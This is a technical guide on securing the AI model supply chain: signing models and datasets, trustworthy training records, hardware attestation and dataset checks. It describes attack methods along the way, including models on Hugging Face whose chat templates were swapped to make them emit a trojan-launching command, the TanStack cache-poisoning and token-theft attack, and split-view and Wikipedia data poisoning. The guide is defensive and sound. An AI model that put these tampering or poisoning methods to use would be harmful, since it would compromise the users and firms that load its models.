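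The denominator includes too many repositories. Düzgün was looking for data hidden in GGUF files (a common format for running models on one's own computer) and for malicious chat templates (small programs that assemble the text a model reads). *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files. All five malicious models were in that group, so the rate is about one in 45,000. *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) adds that the scan covered 572,184 chat templates.

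The scan doesn't show how common other kinds of attack were. A fake like `qwen2-tiny`, which did its damage through a Python script, could have been online during the scan without being counted. The scan also missed anything that Hugging Face had already removed. Two days earlier, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), JFrog had found a fake Llama model that stole passwords and keys, followed five hours later by a second fake that contained no weights and drew no warning from the site. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories that day, so Düzgün's total could not include them.

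Counting suspicious names is another way to measure the problem, but it would overstate the number of attacks because honest users also convert and re-upload models under names close to the originals. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied look-alikes on Hugging Face in *Exploring Typo Squatting Threats in the Hugging Face Ecosystem*.

For a firm, the rate per repository matters less than how its staff choose models. Most repositories get few downloads, but the fake Privacy Filter was at the top of a list that people use to find new models. None of the real attacks described here came from the imitated maker's own account. The first two steps would have stopped all of them, and they take a few minutes per model.

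### Files that change after approval

Two of Düzgün's five finds came from a new account called Mir2k. The account also held 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected soon, such as `Qwen4-27B`. If Alibaba had released a model under that name, a search might have returned Mir2k's repository alongside the real one.

Mir2k uploaded its two working models on 22 and 24 November. Each file contained a Windows trojan in a part that loading software never reads, but its chat template was harmless at first. On 26 November Mir2k replaced both templates. From then on, the models began every answer with a command that would start the trojan if the user ran it.

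Suppose a team had tested one of these models on 25 November, when its chat template was clean and its answers were normal, and had approved it by name. Anyone in the firm who fetched the model two days later would have received an untested file under the approved name. If the team had approved a digest instead, the gate would have blocked the new file.

The digest would not have made the approved file safe, because the version from 25 November already contained the trojan, though not the command to start it. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus tools and scanners for unsafe file formats raised no alert on the live files. KIberblick notes that Hugging Face scans only files under 2 GB, so the firm's own 4 GB model would be too large to scan.

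Digests did help find copies. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but KIberblick found one of the files under a different name on Ollama, another model-sharing site. Its SHA-256 digest matched that of a file in Düzgün's report. A firm that records digests at intake can search its own store the same way when it hears of a bad model.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the first row of the register can now hold the publisher's link to the account, the date of the check, the commit identifier and digest A. But the platform team computed digest A itself from whatever the account was offering that day, so if a thief had taken over the publisher's real account, all five steps would have succeeded with the thief's file. To detect that, the team needs evidence that doesn't depend on the account, such as a signature made with a key that the publisher keeps elsewhere.

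## Sign models and datasets, and verify the signatures

If the publisher keeps its signing key separate from its Hugging Face account, a thief who takes over the account can replace the files but can't sign the replacements with that key. A signature added by the hosting site is weaker because it protects against tampering after the upload but not against a stolen account. Some software registries sign every upload, and *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) points out that a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same registry signature as a genuine one.

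### From a folder of files to a signed bundle

Most model-signing tools follow OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation. Sigstore maintains a free program for it, `model-signing`. A model is usually a folder containing weights, configuration files and a tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model reads), so one OMS signature covers the whole folder.

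1. The program hashes every file. It can also split large files into pieces and hash the pieces in parallel.
2. It lists each file's path and digest in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It puts the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check them, such as a certificate, into one bundle. This is a separate file, `model.sig` by default, so the model's own files don't change.
5. To verify the model, the recipient's program checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files again and compares every digest with the list.

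Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates signature verification on a small IBM model. Verification succeeds at first, then fails after the demonstrator deletes one configuration file. If the publisher had signed each file separately, the remaining signatures would still have been valid. Separate signatures also let someone combine properly signed files from different versions into a model the publisher never released.

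CoSAI suggests also computing a digest of the whole manifest, so that other documents can refer to the model by a single value. If the download consists of several files, the firm can use that value as digest A.

The same format works for datasets. The data seller could sign the folder it delivers, and the firm could write the resulting digest into the contract, which now gives only the dataset's name. That would establish which files the seller delivered, but not whether the seller had the right to license them.

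### Three ways to hold the key

OMS uses the same bundle format whether the signer has a plain key pair, a certificate from an organisation's own authority, or a Sigstore login.

| | Plain key pair | Organisation certificates | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key custody | The signer must keep one private key secret for years | The same, and the certificate authority must protect its own key too | The program discards each key after use, so the signer protects a login account instead |
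| Privacy | Nothing becomes public | Nothing becomes public if the authority is internal | Anyone can see in the public log who signed and when |
| Offline use | Signing and verifying both work | Both work, but news of cancelled certificates needs a connection | Signing needs a connection; verifying can work without one if the machine has Sigstore's current public keys |
| After a theft | Every user must stop accepting the old key, and the signer must re-sign every model | The authority cancels the certificate, which helps only users who check for cancellations | The owner secures the account, finds the thief's signatures in the log and warns users |

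A plain key is the simplest to set up, but it is also the worst to lose because a thief can use it to sign models exactly as the owner would. Storing the key in a hardware device that does the signing makes it harder to copy, and `model-signing` supports such devices. Long-lived keys can also be insecure from the start. *Compromised TLS Certificates* (Schneier, 2026) describes eight web certificates from the Indian company eMudhra whose private keys should have been numbers of about 116 digits, including one whose key was the number 4.

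Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends Sigstore as the default for every training pipeline, which is good advice for models the firm plans to publish. For internal models, the public log would let competitors see which of the firm's accounts or systems sign models and how often. The firm could instead run a private Sigstore instance, which the program has supported since version 1.1.0, or use certificates if it already has a team that manages them.

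### A Sigstore signing from login to log entry

Suppose an engineer at the publisher signs the 8-billion-parameter model. The program opens a browser, and the engineer logs in with a company Google account. Google returns a short-lived token that identifies the account. The program creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the key to the engineer's email address and to Google.

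The certificate is valid for about ten minutes. In that time, the program signs the manifest and records the signature and certificate in Sigstore's transparency log, Rekor. Rekor returns proof that the entry is in the log, and the program stores the proof in the bundle. An automated training system can do the same without a person, using the job's identity.

The firm may verify the model a year later, after the certificate has expired. Its program therefore uses the log entry or a signed timestamp to check whether the signature was made during those ten minutes. If an attacker could backdate a new signature, the certificate's short lifetime would offer no protection.

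Researchers found a way to do this in November 2026. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* explains that Sigstore accepted a degenerate public key, under which one fixed 64-byte signature is valid for every message. An attacker with a single stolen token could get a certificate for that key and a timestamp for that signature, then attach both to new files indefinitely. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes on 22 November, the day Chainguard reported the flaw. The platform team has to install them, and updating `model-signing` may not be enough, because version 1.1.1 accepts any version of Sigstore's Python library from 4.0 onwards.

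Signatures that a thief makes with a stolen account stay valid after the owner regains control, because the certificates were genuine at the time of signing. Users have to reject the digests the thief signed or accept only digests on the publisher's own list of releases.

### Name the signer you expect

Anyone with a Google or GitHub account can make a valid Sigstore signature. The uploader of the fake Privacy Filter could have signed the malware, and a gate that requires only a valid signature would have accepted it, because the signature did come from that uploader. Plain keys have the same problem if a script takes the public key from the bundle, since an impostor's bundle contains the impostor's key.

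The manual for Sigstore's model-signing program, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), has the verifier supply the identity it expects, such as an email address, and the provider that confirmed it. Several companies can confirm an email address, and some may check it less carefully. If the verifier accepts any provider, an attacker can choose the one with the weakest checks.

The platform team should take the expected identity from the publisher's own website, as it did with the account at intake, and record it in the register. It should not copy the identity from the model's README, because an impostor would put their own address there. In its account of a signing experiment with Kaggle, OpenSSF says that signatures end the guessing about whether a model came from Meta or from a spoofed account, but this is true only for users who already know which identity is Meta's.

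For an automated system, the identity is typically the address of a code repository and of a workflow (a script that the hosting site runs) in it. Repository names, like Hugging Face account names, can change hands. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, let GitHub workflows publish packages but tied the permission to the repository's name. Zorz (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that anyone who claimed an abandoned name could publish to the packages that trusted it. GitHub says it has shipped fixes. A model gate that trusts a workflow by name could have the same weakness, so the team should confirm from time to time that the repository still belongs to the publisher.

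A trusted identity can sign a malicious file. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a widely used AI library. According to Nesbitt, the first malicious releases came from the project's own release workflow and had valid attestations. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen token, and those releases had no attestations. A check that required attestations would have blocked the later batch but accepted the first. Attackers also misused a real signing identity in an attack on TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries.

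### Other ways a bad model gets through

Someone can add a file to a signed model's folder without changing the files listed in the manifest. `model-signing` normally rejects such a folder, but version 1.1.0 added an option to ignore unlisted files. The option is convenient when a folder contains harmless notes, but it also lets through an added chat template, which loading software may use automatically. It is safer for the gate to copy only the listed files to the next stage. CoSAI suggests that model-sharing sites could reject uploads that contain files not listed in the manifest.

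The program skips Git's own files, and signers can exclude others. Since version 1.1.0, the bundle has recorded these exclusions, and the verifier's program can skip the same files automatically. The platform team should read the recorded exclusions before relying on the result, because a signature that excludes the configuration file can't be used to verify that file.

The verification program may be faulty. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version on 4 April 2025. Sigstore's *Releases* notes that the next version, 1.0.1, fixed a bug in the command-line program. When verification failed, the program also reported that it had passed, and it exited with the code for success. An automated gate that read only the exit code would have accepted every tampered model. The firm can catch such a bug by testing each gate with two models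 that it ought to reject, one with a missing file, as in Red Hat's demonstration, and one with a valid signature from the wrong person, and by repeating the test after each update.

A signature check can only detect changes made between signing and the check. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that the company signs its models just before publishing them, so the signature doesn't show whether an insider altered the weights between training and release. CoSAI recommends signing at the end of training as well. A check at download can't detect later changes to the copy in the user's storage. OpenSSF wants users to check signatures each time they use a model, including when they build another model from it, and CoSAI would ideally have the check run just before the model is loaded from disk into memory.

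Sigstore presents its transparency log as a safeguard against rogue insiders who sign models in their company's name, but the log works only if somebody reads it. Each company should compare the log entries under its identities with its list of releases, and investigate any entry without a matching release. If the company runs a private instance, somebody outside the group that signs models should do the comparison, because nobody outside the company can see the log.

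A harmful model can also have a valid signature from its real publisher. Mir2k, for example, could have signed both trojan-carrying models under its own name.

### How long verification takes

A verifier has to read and hash every byte. Reading a 16 GB model takes 8 seconds from a solid-state drive at 2 GB per second, and 80 seconds from a network drive at 0.2 GB per second.

Hashing a file can take longer than reading it. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing the 8.6 GB GPT2-XL takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. At that rate, the firm's 16 GB model would take about 48 seconds and its 4 GB file about 12.

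Spoczynski and Melara (2025) of Intel Labs estimate in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that a processor needs 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 GB each. That is 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second, or 6 to 12 seconds for the 16 GB model. At those speeds, a 100 GB model would take 36 to 72 seconds, but they also write that a model of that size can take several minutes. Because these figures disagree, the firm would do better to time its own machines, preferably with SHA-256, which many processors have special instructions to speed up.

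A minute spent checking a model hardly matters at intake, when the download probably took longer. It matters more for a service that adds servers at busy times, since each new server has to check the model before it can answer customers. Teams are therefore most tempted to skip the check at loading, the one that would detect tampering in storage. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who sabotaged the company's internal models.

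The Sentry system moves the hashing to the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model. An ordinary hash function works through a file in order, so it can't use a GPU's thousands of parallel lanes. Sentry splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes each one separately. It then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until one digest remains, forming a Merkle tree. The fastest version reads each layer of the model where it is already stored in GPU memory, and needed only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL. A simpler version, which first copies the layers into one continuous block, needed an extra 8.6 GB.

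The fastest version was 11 to 269 times as fast as an ordinary processor in most tests. The top figure is for SHA3. The processor has special instructions that speed up SHA-256 but not SHA3. With SHA-256, the speedups on the main test machine ranged from 1.1 to 30 times across all versions and models, which is the more useful range for a firm whose register already contains SHA-256 digests. Signing the final digest added about 9 milliseconds.

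Sentry's digest won't match the ones in the register, though, because Sentry hashes the weights in memory as a tree rather than the file on disk. The firm would have to verify the publisher's signature on the files first, then make its own Sentry signature for later loads. Sentry also leaves out anything not loaded as weights, such as a chat template, and runs only on NVIDIA hardware.

For datasets, the difficulty is that training software shuffles the examples and may mix several suppliers' data in each batch. Sentry hashes each example separately and adds up the hashes for each supplier, discarding any overflow so that the total keeps a fixed length. The order of addition makes no difference, and for two sets with no examples in common,

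*digest(S₁) + digest(S₂) = digest(S₁ and S₂ together)*.

After a full pass through the data, each total should equal the digest that the supplier signed. Checking took 5% of data-preparation time for small batches of text and 13% for images, compared with 76% and 41% on an ordinary processor. By the time the totals can be compared, the model has already trained on the data, so the training team needs a rule for what to do with the model if the totals don't match.

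Spoczynski and Melara also hash models on the GPU, mainly to close the gap between checking a model and using it. If a CPU checks the model and then passes it to the GPU, an attacker may be able to change it on the way. Their sample loading code leaves a similar gap because it reads the file once to hash it and again to load it. They say GPU hashing cuts the time for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, which is plausible. But their figure of under a millisecond per gigabyte can't include moving the model to the GPU, which takes about 31 milliseconds per gigabyte at the 32 GB per second they give for that link. Proof from the hardware that the check ran correctly depends on Intel features that their paper lists as future work.

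### Which publishers sign their models

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. A user downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs `model-signing` to verify the signature. A user who follows NVIDIA's instructions gets the certificate from the same service as the model, so an attacker who controlled that service could replace all three. A firm should get the certificate once, confirm it through another channel and keep its own copy.

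NVIDIA's examples of signed models include Llama 3.1, which Meta made. The signature shows that NVIDIA published this copy, so a firm that tells its customers the weights are Meta's is relying on NVIDIA to have checked.

If a publisher signs everything it releases, a missing signature becomes a warning. CoSAI argues that nobody can pass off a model as a publisher's if that publisher signs all its models, but this is true only if users reject unsigned models.

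Elsewhere, signing seems to be rare, though nobody appears to have published a current rate for Hugging Face. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signatures on Hugging Face and three other registries. According to Kalu, Torres-Arias and Davis in *Software Signing*, the study found that most packages were unsigned and that the quality of signatures fluctuated. The measurements predate OMS, so they can't show whether the new format has helped. A firm that required a publisher's signature for every outside model today would probably have to reject most of the models it wanted.

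The tools are still at an early stage. The latest version of `model-signing` in May 2026 was 1.1.1, released on 10 October 2025. Its package listing describes it as alpha software, even though Sigstore called version 1.0 stable. Red Hat offers its own build as a technology preview, dated 27 April 2026 on PyPI (2026), the Python package registry.

### What the firm should sign

The firm doesn't have to wait for publishers. It can sign the dataset and the download at intake, to record which files it approved, and sign the models that it makes itself. CoSAI divides the claims that a signer can make into three categories. An integrity claim gives the model's digest, a provenance claim states what process and inputs produced it, and a property claim states something else about it, such as a test score. CoSAI also sets out three levels of maturity, which would look like this in the firm:

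| Level | What it adds | In the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | A signature ties each model to its creator | The training team signs the fine-tuned model, and the platform team signs the 4 GB file |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | Signatures link a model to the artifacts it came from | The fine-tuned model's signed record names digests A and B, and the 4 GB file's record names C |
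| 3. Structured attestations and policy | Signed records describe how the team made the model, and software enforces rules about them | A gate rejects any model whose training record names an unapproved dataset |

The first level takes one command per artifact. Version 1.1.1 of `model-signing` supports only this level, because its bundles list files and digests but not base models or datasets. Signing at this level would still improve several rows of the register. For example, if the training team signs the fine-tuned model when the run ends, the platform team can confirm that it is converting that model and not an older checkpoint with the same name. The row for the base model would remain just as weak, because the training team's signature on C doesn't show that the run started from A.

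## Keep a training and build record that can be trusted

The firm's only evidence of which base model and dataset the fine-tuning run started from is a configuration file and a log. The training team wrote both and could have edited them afterwards. A build attestation is better evidence if a system outside the team's control creates it during the run.

### What the record contains

Software teams already make such records when they build a package from source code. Many use in-toto, an open framework for signed statements about each step in a supply chain. It also lets a project's owner specify who should carry out each step and in what order, so that others can check that this happened (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, *Atlas*, 2025). The same four parts work for a training run.

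| Part of the record | For a software package | For the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | The service that ran the build | The service that ran the training job |
| Inputs | The source code's commit and the libraries' digests | Digests A (the download) and B (the dataset), the training code's commit and the container image's digest |
| Parameters | The build script and its options | The training script, learning rate, number of passes through the data and random seed |
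| Output | The package's digest | Digest C |

If the training script writes the record, anyone who can edit the script can make it record one model's digest while loading another. SLSA's build levels are mostly about who writes the record.

### SLSA's build levels

SLSA's *Build* sets out four levels.

| Level | Who writes the record | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody | Nothing |
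| 1 | The build system, perhaps without a signature | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
| 2 | A hosted service, which also signs it | Changes to the package after the build |
| 3 | A hosted service that isolates jobs from each other and from the signing key | Tampering during the build as well |

Forging a record is trivial at SLSA level 1. Level 2 makes it take a deliberate attack, but SLSA warns that the attack may be easy. Level 2 mostly deters people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired.

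At level 3, the service must also stop jobs from influencing one another, even within the same project, and keep the signing key away from any step that users write. A developer who can change what runs in the job may be able to take over the signing at level 2, but at level 3 they would first have to break the service's own defences.

The conference talk *From 0 to SLSA Level 3* says, "Most teams say “SLSA” when they mean Level 2". Because the signature looks the same at Level 2 and Level 3, a firm that receives an attestation should ask which service produced it and how that service isolates its jobs.

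### The TanStack attack

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm in about six minutes. Kennedy (2026) notes in *Shai-Hulud compromises the @tanstack ecosystem* that TanStack's maintainers had taken the recommended precautions. They all used two-factor login and stored no long-lived publishing token that someone could steal, and every release had a signed attestation.

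The attackers didn't need a maintainer's account. According to the official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), they combined three known weaknesses in the way TanStack used GitHub Actions, the service that ran its builds:

1. One of TanStack's workflows, which measured the size of packages, ran code from outsiders' proposed changes with the project's own privileges. The attackers proposed a change that contained hostile code.
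2. The hostile code put altered files into a cache, a store of downloaded libraries that different jobs shared to save time.
3. The genuine release workflow later loaded those files, which let the attackers' code run inside it. The code searched the job's memory for the short-lived token that identified the job, then used the token to publish packages directly to npm.

Nobody had changed the release workflow itself. Every field in the attestations was accurate, including TanStack's repository, its release workflow, its main branch and GitHub's hosted machines, but none covered the altered files from the cache.

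The packages stole passwords and cloud keys from the machines that installed them, and used stolen credentials to spread. According to SLSA, the attack affected more than 170 packages, including some under the name of the AI company Mistral. A training machine that installed one could have had its keys stolen too.

Several reports said the packages had valid level 3 attestations. SLSA's maintainers replied that the signatures were valid but that npm's built-in attestations reach only level 2. The maintainers have an interest in defending their top level, but their published requirements support their reply. Level 3 forbids both the shared cache and the exposed token that the attack relied on.

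Most of the checks that a careful user might have run would have passed:

| Check | Result for the malicious packages |
|---|---|
| Is the signature valid? | Pass |
| Does the attestation give TanStack's repository? | Pass |
| Does it give the expected builder, workflow and branch? | Pass |
| Did the run that published the package succeed? | Fail |

Kennedy sensibly recommends allowing only one workflow on one branch to publish. Going by SLSA's account, this would not have stopped the attack, because the stolen token came from the approved workflow and branch.

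The last check would have worked because both runs that published malicious packages failed. The workflow's tests had found a problem, but the packages were already on npm. SLSA's maintainers say an alert for packages published by failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes, although standard verification tools don't check whether the run succeeded. A more careful attacker could have let the tests pass, so the alert can't replace isolation.

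A separate cache for each job would have kept the hostile code out of the release workflow. Keeping the signing identity out of the job's reach would have limited the damage even if the code had got in some other way. But Level 3 doesn't require a project to review its source code or avoid unsafe workflows, so TanStack would still have had to fix the workflow that let outsiders in. If TanStack's builds were reproducible, an independent rebuild from the same source could also have exposed the change.

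GitHub has since closed part of this route. Under its *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), jobs that an outsider can start can still read the main branch's cache but can no longer write to it. A separate GitHub change (2026) makes it harder to run outsiders' code with a project's privileges, but projects can opt out. Jobs that start when a team member pushes code can still write to the shared cache, so a malicious insider might be able to poison it.

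To reach level 3 on GitHub, a project has to run its builds through a shared workflow that individual developers don't write. SLSA's maintainers acknowledge that this moves the trust to whoever controls the shared workflow. The firm should therefore give that control to someone outside the team whose work the workflow records.

### Record the fine-tuning run

The firm's training team probably has less protection than TanStack had. An engineer who starts a run by hand can usually edit the script, the configuration and the log. Many teams also use an experiment tracker, such as Weights & Biases, to record settings and results as a model trains. Spoczynski and colleagues note that these records are typically unauthenticated. An engineer could therefore send the tracker a false dataset name.

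The platform team can set up a training service that makes the record itself:

1. An engineer submits the training code's commit, the settings and the digests of the approved inputs.
2. The service copies the inputs into a read-only folder, hashes the copies and rejects any that don't match.
3. It starts the job in a fresh container that has no internet access, no shared cache and no access to the signing key.
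4. When the job ends, the service hashes the output, notes whether the job succeeded and signs the record.
5. It stores the record where the training team can read it but can't change or delete it.

The service has to hash the inputs before the run because someone could replace the files by the time it ends. Read-only copies also prevent anyone from changing a file between hashing and training.

Some inputs are easy to leave out of the record. The base model's digest should cover its tokenizer, because a different tokenizer changes what the model learns from the same text. If the team cleans or reformats the dataset before training, the new version will no longer match digest B, so that step needs its own record with both digests. If a run stops and resumes from a checkpoint, the record should list the checkpoint as an input too. Otherwise, someone could swap the checkpoint during the pause,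 and the record would still show a run that began with A.

Blocking the training job's internet access matters as much as hashing its inputs. With access, a script could receive the approved model but download another one and train that instead. The record would still list digest A as an input, which would be true but misleading. If the job can reach only the inputs in the record, the script can't download a substitute. This restriction also gives the firm its first real evidence that the run used the purchased dataset and nothing else. Somebody still has to read the script, because a job can ignore a file it receives, and a script or container image can contain hidden data.

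Notebooks make it harder to keep a trustworthy record. A notebook is a document containing pieces of code that an engineer can run in any order, with results staying in memory between pieces. An engineer might load one dataset, train on it, then edit the line that names the dataset and save the file. The saved notebook would then show a run that never happened, perhaps without the engineer intending it. Notebook code also usually runs with the engineer's own credentials, so if the notebook can use a signing key, the engineer can also use it to sign anything else.

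Shared clusters, where many people run jobs on the same machines, have a weakness much like TanStack's. Users often share a folder of models to avoid repeated downloads. If one user's job can overwrite a file in that folder, another user's job may load altered weights under the approved name. Administrators may also be able to edit the logs. Spoczynski and colleagues add that older job schedulers often lack the monitoring needed for detailed records.

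The training team can still use notebooks and the cluster for experiments, as long as it runs the final version through the service. Two runs with the same settings can produce different weights, so the firm has to test and release the model from the recorded run, not the one from the engineer's notebook.

The platform team can use the same service to convert the model to 4 bits and keep a record that links digests C and D. *Atlas* also puts the hash of each input's record in the next record, so someone who starts with the 4 GB file can follow the chain back and notice if a record has changed. The firm should also refuse any model from a failed run.

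### Let the processor sign the record

The firm still has to trust whoever administers the training service, because an administrator could alter its software or misuse its key. That may be acceptable for the firm's own records, but it is less so when a contractor does the training or a customer wants evidence that doesn't depend on the firm's word.

Some server processors from Intel and AMD can reduce this trust by running a confidential virtual machine, whose memory other software on the same hardware can't read or change. *Laminator* (2024) presented the first software framework for attesting facts about machine-learning models with protected hardware. It used an older Intel technology and didn't scale to large generative models. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues extended the idea to language models on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU in *PAL\*M* (2026).

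For a fine-tuning run, their system works like this:

1. As the virtual machine is created, the processor's protected software hashes its image, which includes the code that will do the training and hashing.
2. The GPU proves that it is a genuine NVIDIA device in confidential mode, and the two chips set up an encrypted connection.
3. Code in the virtual machine hashes the base model, tokenizer, settings and dataset, runs the fine-tuning, and hashes the new model.
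4. The processor combines those hashes with the hash of the virtual machine's image and a challenge from whoever requested the run, which stops anyone from passing off an old record as new. A protected Intel program signs the result.

The processor signs whatever hashes the code in the virtual machine produces, together with a hash of that code, but it doesn't check the training itself. A contractor could build a virtual machine that misreports its dataset, and the processor would still sign the false record. The firm would notice only if it knew the hash of an image that reports correctly and compared it with the signed code hash. Somebody the firm trusts therefore has to read the code and publish the expected hash.

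Large datasets cause another problem because they don't fit into the protected memory. Training software reads them from an ordinary disk a few records at a time, in random order, so an attacker could change a record after the system has hashed the dataset. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the training code reads it, and multiplies the results together:

*dataset hash = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × … × h(record n, n) mod p*

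Here *h* is a hash function that returns a number and *p* is a 2,048-bit prime. As with Sentry's sums, the code can read the records in any order and get the same final value. Each hash also covers the record's position in the dataset, so an attacker can't swap two records unnoticed.

The result won't match digest B, an ordinary SHA-256 digest. To link the two, PAL\*M can run a separate job that computes both values from the same data and attests to the pair. This took 3.65 milliseconds per record, or about three minutes for a 52,000-record dataset.

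A similar record can cover an evaluation by listing the hashes of the model, the tokenizer, the test set and the score. The firm's product team can rerun the tests, so the record is more useful to a customer who isn't allowed to have the weights but wants to know that the advertised score belongs to the model on sale. The customer would still need a way to recognise the test set's hash.

### What hardware attestation costs

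Chantasantitam and colleagues measured how much time their hashing and signing added to jobs that already ran in a confidential virtual machine.

| Job | Dataset in protected memory | Dataset on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing a dataset of books | 0.44% | 37.64% |
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.014% | 5.61% |
| Fine-tuning three models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters | 0.10–0.19% | 1.40–2.27% |
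| Testing the same three models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 0.93–2.46% | 7.69–11.24% |
| Quantising an 8-billion-parameter model | 4.81% (no dataset) | – |

The percentages vary because hashing a record from disk always takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds, while the time needed to process the record varies. Fine-tuning took 197 to 376 milliseconds per record, so the hashing was hard to notice, but preparing the data took only about 4 milliseconds.

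Attestation would add little time to the firm's training run. The 52,000-example dataset in the tests took up only about 85 MB, so there was little reason not to hold it in memory. With the data there, attestation added about 31 seconds to a run of nearly four and a half hours on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Most of that was probably spent hashing the 15 GB base model. The tests trained only a small adapter, so a firm that retrains all the weights would need perhaps another half a minute to hash the second large file this produces.

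These figures leave out the overhead of the confidential virtual machine itself. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports an overhead on these newer GPUs of under 1% for a well-configured job on one GPU, but 10% to 13% for training on eight. The difference comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs. However, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that encrypting input and output can still add substantial overhead to training on large amounts of data. A firm should therefore time a short run on its own hardware before it agrees to a deadline.

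*Atlas* reports a training overhead of under 8% but calls its tests preliminary. Intel employees wrote the paper, and the system uses Intel processors. The prototype doesn't cover the GPU, where most training takes place. PAL\*M used a single GPU in its tests and leaves attested training across many machines to future work. This design is therefore not yet ready for a publisher that trains a large model on thousands of GPUs.

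Mathematical proofs of training, which don't depend on special hardware, are still far slower. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, cite an overhead of 518 to 4,200 times the training time for logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model.

### What the firm still has to trust

The problem that TanStack had can still occur on confidential hardware. The processor hashes the virtual machine's image at startup, so the signed hash will still match the approved image if an attacker later exploits a flaw in a training library. The attacker could then change the weights after the code has hashed them, or make the code report false hashes.

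The same research group built a system called EVOLVE to detect this kind of interference. It rewrites a program so that a small monitor checks nearly every write to memory and every jump to an address the program computes as it runs. The monitor keeps four flags, one each for the job's start, its finish, forbidden writes, and forbidden jumps. The processor signs the flags along with the job's inputs and outputs, and the record counts as valid only if the flags show that the job started and finished with no forbidden writes or jumps.

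EVOLVE isn't ready for the firm's model. It has been tested on small classifiers answering requests, but not on training a language model. On average, a request took 1.07 times as long with decision trees and 2.13 times as long with small neural networks. For now, the best protection is to keep the virtual machine's software to a minimum, update its libraries and, as in any level 3 service, give the job only its declared inputs.

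The firm also has to trust anyone with physical access to the machine. SecurityWeek describes TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments. Some were attestation keys, which the researchers could also use to defeat NVIDIA's confidential mode and run AI jobs without any protection. Someone with such a key could sign a false training record that passes the usual checks. According to SC Media, the device used cheap off-the-shelf electronics, and neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix.

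PAL\*M's security claims don't cover physical attacks like this one. A contractor that owns its servers could carry one out, so a hardware-signed record from the contractor's own building is weaker evidence than one from a large cloud provider with no stake in the result. The register should therefore list who had physical access to the machine and which processor signed the record.

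## Check what data a model was trained on

Two rows of the firm's register record claims about the purchased dataset. The first is that the seller may license it for training, and the second is that the training team used only this dataset. To check these claims, the firm has to find out whether the files are the dataset the seller described, whether the firm may use them as the licence label says, and whether the model was trained on them alone. Each question needs its own check because, for example, a proper licence for the dataset doesn't show that the team trained the model on it.

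### Fix the dataset's contents

A dataset often keeps its name while its contents change. Suppose the seller deletes 120 records after a complaint and keeps selling the rest as dataset Z. The new files have a new digest, so the firm can tell the versions apart if it hashed both. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, recommends signing the original version and having whoever later changes it sign the revised one. It also advises buyers to sign a dataset when they receive it, and to abort a training run if the database that holds the data fails its certificate check. The signed record of the deletion should give the old digest, the new digest and the reason for the change.

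Some large datasets are lists of web addresses that point to images or text. A hash of the list can verify the addresses but not the content stored at them. If a domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different content at the old addresses. Two teams could then start from the same correctly signed list and train on different data. NSA calls this attack split-view poisoning and names two image collections, LAION-2B and COYO-700M, as vulnerable. It estimates that an attacker can often buy enough domains for the attack for about $1,000, and for as little as $60 for COYO-700M.

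A dataset's curator can guard against changed items by publishing a hash of each item next to its address. Anyone who downloads an item then hashes it and discards it if the hashes don't match. This check also rejects items with harmless changes, such as a photo that its owner has recompressed, so the usable part of the dataset shrinks over time. A firm that expects to train on the dataset more than once should download and check the items once, then sign and keep its own copy.

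Hashing every item doesn't help if the data was already bad when the curator collected it. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month at predictable times, so an attacker who edits pages just before a snapshot can get false text into it before other editors notice. NSA cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The snapshot's hash would still match. Data scraped directly from the web is even harder to check because there is no curated original to hash. One option NSA suggests is to trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites.

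### Read the licence behind the label

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache-2.0 let anyone reuse a work as long as they pass on the licence text and copyright notice. On Hugging Face, the licence label is another line that the uploader types into the README, and the licence text may be missing.

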